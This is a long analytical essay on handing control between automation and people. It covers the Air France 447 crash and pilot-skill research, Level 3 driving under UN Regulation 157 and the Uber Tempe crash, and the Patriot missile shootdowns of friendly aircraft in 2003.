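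It was also unclear which of the two copilots had control. The side-sticks do not move together, so neither man could easily see what the other was doing. At one point the second copilot took control, and the first took it back almost at once without saying anything. Near the end both moved their sticks at the same time.

A poor handover explains the first few seconds better than it explains what followed. The BEA finds it fairly easy to explain why the pilot first pulled back on the stick, but much harder to explain why he kept doing so. It offers several possible reasons, including stress, fixation on the roll, and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but does not choose between them. Other A330 and A340 crews who lost their speed readings in cruise also tended to dismiss the stall warning and skip the emergency manoeuvre, but they did not crash. The design made an accident more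 likely, but something in how this crew flew made a temporary fault fatal.

### Do pilots forget how to fly?

None of the three pilots had trained for a situation quite like this one. Both copilots had practised approaches to a stall in a simulator, but at low altitude and expecting the warning. All three had done an exercise with unreliable speed readings in the previous year, but it produced none of the failure messages that filled the screen during the accident. The BEA also noted that the pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

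One experiment on whether pilots lose skills this way included blocked speed sensors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. They distinguished hand-eye skills, which consist of scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, which include keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering what comes next and recognising a failed instrument.

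To test the first kind, the researchers had each pilot follow a route with the autopilot, then by hand with guidance from the flight director, then by hand without it. Only two of the 16 pilots reported ever practising with all these aids off. Each pilot had three assignments of each kind during the arrival, so there were 48 of each kind in total.

| Errors out of 48 | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
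|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 10 knots off speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| More than 300 feet off altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The pilots made more errors when flying by hand, but the differences in this phase were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that hand-eye skills were rusty but largely intact, though a study of 16 pilots could easily have missed a moderate decline.

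The pilots did less well on the mental tasks. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. They could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and prepare the next step. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

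Then the researchers disabled the automatic failure alerts and introduced faults. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their altitude although correct altimeters were in view. With the speed sensors blocked, all 16 said something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem. But 15 also followed the false speed until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the pilot of Flight 447 did not do. Half resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

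The experimenters also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight had more stall warnings during the speed failure (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots preserve their cognitive skills by following the flight while the automation works. The correlation fits that idea but does not prove it, because a less capable pilot might both daydream more and cope worse with failures.

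These findings qualify Bainbridge's warning that physical skill fades without use, but they do not establish that the Air France pilots had enough manual skill and failed only to diagnose the problem. The pilots in Casner's study flew a familiar aircraft type with its usual handling near an airport, while the Air France copilot had to fly in thin air under an unusual control law.

Other research is less reassuring about manual flying skills. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots on a 45-minute approach and landing without the flight director, and found that practice and training significantly affected their performance. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul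 pilots, and that recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. These results are compatible with Casner's if manual skills decline slowly from a high level, which a larger sample can detect.

Regulators have moved towards more practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path advised airlines to maintain manual flying skills through both training and ordinary flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice in 2013. Since 2019, US rules have also required airline pilots to use a simulator to practise manual flight without reliable speed readings and recovery from a full stall. Casner's results suggest that the kind of practice matters. Hand-flying while following the flight director, which 11 of his 16 pilots did at least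 sometimes, probably does little to maintain instrument scanning, and no form of hand-flying gives pilots practice in diagnosis.

### One pilot in cruise

If pilots have little to do in cruise, an airline may ask why it needs two. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can be at the controls while the others rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, these flights would carry two pilots, and each would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to examine the idea, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*.

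Supporters point out that airlines have been shrinking crews since the 1950s, when a cockpit might also hold a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. They expect the proposal to save money, ease pilot shortages and give pilots more opportunities to sleep. A properly designed aircraft might also never hand over control as Flight 447 did, since the proposal requires an autopilot that remains available after a system failure.

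The Dutch and German aerospace centres carried out a study for EASA that combined simulator experiments, interviews, a survey and a literature review. In June 2025, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in the *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two.

Sleep was one reason. A person who has just woken is groggy, a state called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. The emergency on Flight 447 lasted less than five. The captain reached the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. A sleeping colleague is therefore no backup for a failure that develops so quickly. In the experiments, sleep inertia did not measurably affect crews' performance, but crews whose solo period ended early had trouble working as a team again.

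The study also found no adequate replacement for monitoring by a second pilot. In a simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot had become incapacitated, and the available sensors are less reliable than a colleague, particularly when the impairment is subtle. Software can check only some of a pilot's actions. The lone pilot must also stay strapped in for two and a half hours, including the time the other pilot needs to recover from sleep, while healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

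Saying that safety "cannot be demonstrated" is a weaker claim than saying the systems are unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study could not assess how well they would work. Rutten and colleagues also did not expect the savings unless regulators relaxed the limits on working hours.

In January 2025, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 and made the safety of "smart cockpits" its first priority (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, the agency said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports that EASA did not foresee single-pilot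 airliners in the next decade.

Airbus acknowledged the study's conclusions and said that, for the foreseeable future, safety required a well-rested, competent human pilot in command of a robust system. This wording would allow a second pilot to be asleep. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, called the study a "reality check" but warned that the motives for cutting crews remained. The international pilots' federation IFALPA goes further and doubts that anyone could ever reduce the added risks to a tolerable level. Pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers have sales, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence without test results.

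Both sides can cite fatigue. In a survey of 7,200 European pilots, described in AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. If the figure is even roughly right, pilots left alone at the controls would sometimes nod off. Supporters can reply that longer breaks would leave pilots less tired, but Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether they would.

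Flight 447 does not settle the dispute. Both pilots at the controls were awake, and neither recognised the stall. But the pilot who was not flying noticed the climb within about 20 seconds and said so. If he had been asleep, nobody would have told the flying pilot to descend.

### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, used Flight 447 as an example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The last person to touch the controls is the easiest to blame because their actions are the most visible.

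The BEA investigates to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame, and its analysis examines the training, the missing failure message and the erratic stall warning that lay behind the crew's actions. It repeatedly notes that other crews reacted in similar ways, and most of its 41 recommendations concern problems no pilot could have fixed in flight. Its list of causes, read alone, can still make the crew a crumple zone that takes the blame for the system's failures, because five of the six events listed are things the crew did or failed to do.

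The companies' defence was closer to what Elish describes, as both denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. The prosecution accused Air France of failing to train its pilots for iced-up sensors, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines and ensure such training. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) cites an investigation that found Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002.

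In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that no one had proved those mistakes caused the crash. The companies remained liable under civil law. Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they then appealed against it and requested convictions in November 2025 (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

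On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. The French pilots' union welcomed the ruling and said it would be unacceptable to blame the pilots alone.

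The appeal court thus refused to let the pilots act as a crumple zone that absorbs the companies' blame, but the ruling came 17 years after the crash and the fines are trivial for companies of this size. The court's reasoning resembles the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because the court looked beyond the cockpit for people who knew about the hazard and could have acted on it.

Elish's concept fits the case imperfectly in another respect, because the flying pilot had control in the ordinary sense. The aircraft would have responded had he pushed the nose down in time. He could not use that control because he did not understand what was happening, and much of the responsibility for that lies with the people who designed the warnings and the training. The word "solely" still seems too strong as an account of the causes, given that the BEA could not explain why he kept pulling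 back on the stick. It may be defensible in law, where a pilot's mistake need not excuse a company that helped to bring it about. Both companies have said they will appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

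## Automated cars that ask the driver to take over

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Engineers call this Level 3 automation, after a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The driver may look away from the road until the request comes. Most driving automation on sale is Level 2, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates but the driver must watch it constantly.

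The pilots of Flight 447 received control instantly, in an aircraft that could not stop. By contrast, the main international rule for Level 3 cars requires the car to keep driving while the driver gets ready to take over, and to stop if the driver never responds.

### The handover under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and keep it in its lane. Drivers can use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It first limited the systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

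The car must ask the driver to take over in four kinds of situation:

- The car is approaching a point it knew about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond.
- The car meets something it did not know about, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.
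- A fault affects the system. Again the request must be immediate.
- The driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt or seems unavailable. To count as available, a driver must have shown at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or moving their head, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it makes the request.

The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If the driver is watching a film on the car's built-in screen, the film stops. Within four seconds the warning must grow stronger and include something the driver can feel.

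While it waits for the driver to take over, the car must keep driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the road. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless a severe fault occurs, in which case it may begin immediately.

The car may count grabbing the wheel as a response only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. Drivers can also take over by using the off switch, or by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel. The car may then phase out its steering support, but it must not switch to a more limited mode that still steers or controls the speed. This rule keeps drivers from believing that the car is still doing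 part of the driving.

In the stopping manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to slow by no more than 4 metres per second every second. If its system is approved for more than 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise, it may stop in its own lane. The driver can take over until the car stops. After that, the car will not move off without manual input, and the system stays disabled until the driver restarts the engine.

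These limits determine how far ahead the car has to plan. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds it must wait, and needs at least another 163 metres to stop at the intended braking rate. It therefore has to ask the driver to take over at least 524 metres before a motorway exit.

If a crash is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without relying on the driver, and allows it to delay giving up control until the danger has passed. The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any operating speed. The drafters accepted that it would not avoid every collision, but they forbade it to switch itself off in response to a situation that had become too difficult.

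### How long do drivers take?

The largest collection of evidence is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers first intervened an average of 2.72 seconds after a take-over request or critical event, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Part of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, and people with time to spare tend to check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. Other differences matter more for safety. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds to the takeover time, and drivers were about one second slower on their first takeover than on their next. An owner who has not had a request for weeks may respond more like someone taking over for the first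 time.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. In a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers busy with another task were slower, and their response times varied more. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton argued that designers should design for the full range of response times rather than the average.

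| Response time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 10 s (earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest driver without time pressure) | 428 m | 928 m |

The 10-second rule gives an average driver more than three times as long as they need, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took much longer than 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car would start to slow after 10 seconds and could stop about nine seconds later, before this driver had done anything. That is much better than a crash, but a stationary car on or beside a motorway is still a hazard. The driver might have responded faster if the warning had grown stronger, since nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to hurry.

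The averages may also overstate how well drivers respond. Some participants in takeover experiments never respond, and researchers leave them out of the average because they have no response time. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the rare, extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show how much time is safe to give drivers. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response could not injure anyone.

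Researchers have since tried to work out how much time a car should give drivers to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, in which the recommended times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments had used 7 seconds, but some researchers doubted that this was enough. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended times left them another 6 seconds. The total, about 8.7 seconds, is slightly less than the UN's 10.

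A takeover request can come too early, because a driver who sees no problem ahead may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current traffic and add a margin. A car could observe whether the driver is holding a phone, but would have more difficulty detecting whether they were deep in thought. An overconfident prediction would leave the slowest drivers with the least margin.

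### Why hands on the wheel come before good control

Experimenters usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which may be turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake a tenth of the way down, but a driver can do either without understanding the traffic.

Drivers move their hands back to the wheel largely by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. But the time they need to understand the situation does vary. A driver who must change lanes in heavy traffic has to find the other cars, judge their speeds and choose a gap, and the steering wheel provides none of this information.

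A fast takeover can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers under time pressure or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Engineers who aim only to shorten takeover times might therefore cause more of these reactions. An earlier warning helps the driver more, and it requires sensors with a longer range.

The UN's attentiveness check addresses part of this problem, because a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone fails it. But a camera can only detect where the driver is looking, and an experiment by the carmaker Volvo showed how much that can miss.

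*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, reports a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour while following another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the automated car did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

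These drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the object. They received no takeover request, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to one. But it suggests that a driver can pass a check on gaze and hands without realising that they need to act. A clear request addresses this lack of awareness, provided the car detects the problem.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel. The operator's job was to notice hazards and intervene, because Uber had not designed the software to prompt her to take over when it detected an emergency.

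The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane | None |
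| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected her in time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

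Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

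The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much difference that second made. If the car had braked steadily at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h instead of 63. But the software also limited how abruptly braking could increase, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at more than 50 km/h.

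An alarm at the start of the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably not have saved the pedestrian either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The more serious failure was that the software recognised the danger so late that the operator's only useful warning was her own view of the road.

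The operator was streaming a television programme, according to her phone records, and video from inside the car shows her looking down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

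The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when automation works well. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its cameras could have revealed the phone use, but it rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving. The NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors.

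In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the operator could have done her job and chose to watch her phone. She was negligent, but Uber had built a test programme in which one person's inattention could be fatal, and it did little to check whether operators were paying attention.

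Uber later restored Volvo's safety systems, put a second operator back in each car and made the software keep an object's history after reclassifying it. It told investigators that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). If that is right, better software would have helped Herzberg more than a better handover.

### Sharing the wheel instead of trading it

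The Tempe operator had no manual task until something went wrong. Another approach, called haptic shared control, keeps the driver steering all the time while the automation pushes on the same wheel. The driver feels the software's steering as a force and can yield to it or resist. Under traded control, either the driver or the software has full authority.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded steering in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four drivers wore virtual reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while the car held its speed at 50 km/h. Each driver completed one manual run, four with shared steering and four with traded steering. In every automated run, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning,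 and the driver had to prevent the collision.

In the traded version, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel. It began to take control back once the driver had relaxed that force for more than a second. The researchers measured how quickly drivers reacted, how hard they steered and how close they came to a collision. After each automated run, the drivers rated the experience on seven scales, including how much control they felt they had and how responsible they felt.

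With shared steering, drivers reacted faster, made their strongest correction with less force and kept a greater margin from the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time was large (1.33 standard deviations), and the difference in safety margin was modest (0.35). Drivers also tended to report feeling more in control and understanding the car better, though these ratings were exploratory. Feelings of responsibility did not clearly differ. Some drivers complained that abrupt takeovers in the traded version forced them to readjust.

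The advantage in reaction time may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. In both versions the clock started when the software began its dangerous manoeuvre, but it stopped at the first conflict between driver and software in shared control and at the transfer of authority in traded control. The safety margin does not depend on when the clock stopped, so it is better evidence.

Drivers' sense of control did not reliably match their actual control. Those who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs, although the software followed a fixed path and did not adapt to them. A manufacturer could therefore make a car feel more cooperative without making it safer.

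The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came mostly from the university, and knew that the automation might fail. The traded version also gave no takeover requests, so the experiment did not test the kind of handover that Regulation 157 requires. Shared steering keeps drivers engaged, but it cannot free them to read or watch a film, which is the main reason to buy a Level 3 car. It may be more useful during the handover itself, and the UN rule allows for this by letting the car fade out its corrective steering.

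### Where things stand in 2026

Few manufacturers have sold cars that ask the driver to take over. Honda leased a small number in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW offered a similar system in its 7 Series from 2024. In early 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class after weak demand and high costs. Britain still keeps a list of cars that count as self-driving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes lane keeping under Regulation 157 as one of the first such systems to reach the market.

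UN regulators have been working on broader rules for automated driving, including vehicles with no driver to take over. They aimed to adopt the rules in June 2026.

Driverless taxis already operate, but people still help them remotely. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, said in 2024 that its cars can send a question to a remote helper when they meet a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure. The helper looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route, but does not steer. The software remains in control throughout and can reject the advice.

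This avoids handing the controls to someone far away who has only just seen the scene. But it means the helper cannot prevent a sudden collision, so the car must be able to drive or stop safely while it waits for an answer. A wrong answer can still cause harm if the software acts on it.

### Should cars ask drivers to take over?

One of the best-known arguments against asking drivers to take over comes from Waymo. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that after tests in 2013, when Waymo was still part of Google, the company had abandoned a motorway system that relied on the driver. Cameras had shown employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. The company decided to build cars that would not need a driver.

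Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and gives them less practice. This applies to automated cars too, since roadworks and bad weather can trigger a takeover request. Airlines can send their pilots to a simulator to practise, but car owners aren't required to do this. A driver who takes over also becomes responsible for the driving again, perhaps only seconds after looking up from a film.

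Supporters of Level 3 can answer that Level 2 drivers have a harder task. They must watch a machine that almost never fails, and both the Volvo experiment and the Tempe crash show how badly people can do this. A Level 3 driver does not have to notice the problem, because the car announces it, keeps driving and has a fallback if the driver does not respond. Motorways are also relatively simple, so carmakers can offer Level 3 there long before they can build a car that drives everywhere.

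The supporters' argument depends on whether the car can reliably stop somewhere safe without the driver. If it can, a slow driver causes delay and some added risk from a stationary vehicle, and the takeover request mainly serves to continue the journey. If it can't, the driver is an emergency backup who has been allowed to stop paying attention. Regulation 157 mostly achieves a reliable fallback, so takeover on request seems defensible on motorways. The weak point is a severe failure, when the regulation allows that the system may no longer meet its requirements and requires only that it aim for a safe transition to the driver. The driver may then have much less than 10 seconds to take over, so the case for these cars depends on such failures being very rare.

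## Patriot missiles and human control of weapons

The Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In one of its modes, it can choose a target and fire unless its crew intervenes. A crew that waits may let a real missile through, whereas a Level 3 car can slow down while it waits for its driver. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

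### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station mounted on a truck. The radar follows each object it detects, and the computer uses the object's track, a record of its positions over time, to identify it. Its speed, height and course may fit the profile of an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery also sends out a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A missing reply counts as evidence that the object is hostile, although it may only mean that the aircraft's equipment has failed. Operators see the computer's conclusion as a symbol on their screens.

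*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, an operator supervises the system, which fires unless the operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that were too fast for step-by-step human control. The war left the Army confident in the automatic mode, and it came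 to rely on it. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) blames the breadth of these criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

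The crew of one battery saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The crew could not easily check with anyone else, because their communications gear was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio relay.

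The operators had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and they fired when the Tornado was 25 kilometres away.

The crew could have prevented the shooting by waiting, since the British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives if the symbol was right, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". People outside the control station had more time to prevent the accident. For example, planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the Patriot batteries.

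### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A system in automatic mode could then not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. This was an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until a condition is met.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq, when a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The battery reported it to the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all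 seeing the same hostile missile.

The tactical director, an officer at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready removed the last barrier to firing, and the system launched. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have left the decision to fire with an operator. By Hawley's account, nobody in the chain decided to fire, whereas according to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

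The crew could have called up data showing whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, reports that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. Even that check might have misled the crew. Hawley believes that radar interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding nothing there, locked on to White's aircraft nearby. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so it is hard to establish what the crew saw.

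About 160 kilometres to the south, another battery's display began showing White's flight leader as a missile. The battery had orders to launch, but because it was farther back, its officers had time to look more closely at the flight data, and they held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen missile symbols at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. Riggs attributes both accounts to unnamed Army sources.

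An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, decided against disciplinary action.

### When is a veto control?

An operator who sees only a missile symbol cannot tell a correct symbol from a mistaken one. The operator can accept every symbol or reject every symbol. In 2003 Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. Blocking all eleven engagements would have saved the aircraft and let nine missiles through. To do better, an operator needs evidence that the classification does not already contain. Its effect is

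*odds after the check = odds before × (chance of this reading from a missile ÷ chance of this reading from an aircraft)*

If the starting odds are the record of 9 to 2, a missile is 82% likely. Suppose the operator now reads a speed that 90% of aircraft but only 5% of missiles would show (both figures are invented). The odds fall to 4.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 4, and the chance that the object is a missile drops to 20%. If the new reading repeats the evidence behind the symbol, it is about equally likely for a missile or an aircraft once the symbol is known, so the odds barely change. The reports about White's aircraft had this problem. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, but they used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

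Riggs found that Patriots had displayed hundreds of false missile tracks, so the true odds that any one missile symbol was a real missile were probably worse than 9 to 2. Crews ignored most of the false tracks, so vetoes did sometimes work. In Kuwait before the invasion, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!", evidently knowing something that the display did not show. The missile symbol turned out to be a Navy F/A-18.

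The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explained why false alarms mattered so much in this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriots engaged. The two aircraft lost accounted for only about one in 20,000 flights, but for two of the eleven engagements. When real targets are this rare, even a small chance of error per friendly flight can mean that a large share of shots are fired at friendly aircraft.

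The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it found that IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units did not share a reliable picture of the sky. It also found that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but poorly suited skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training.

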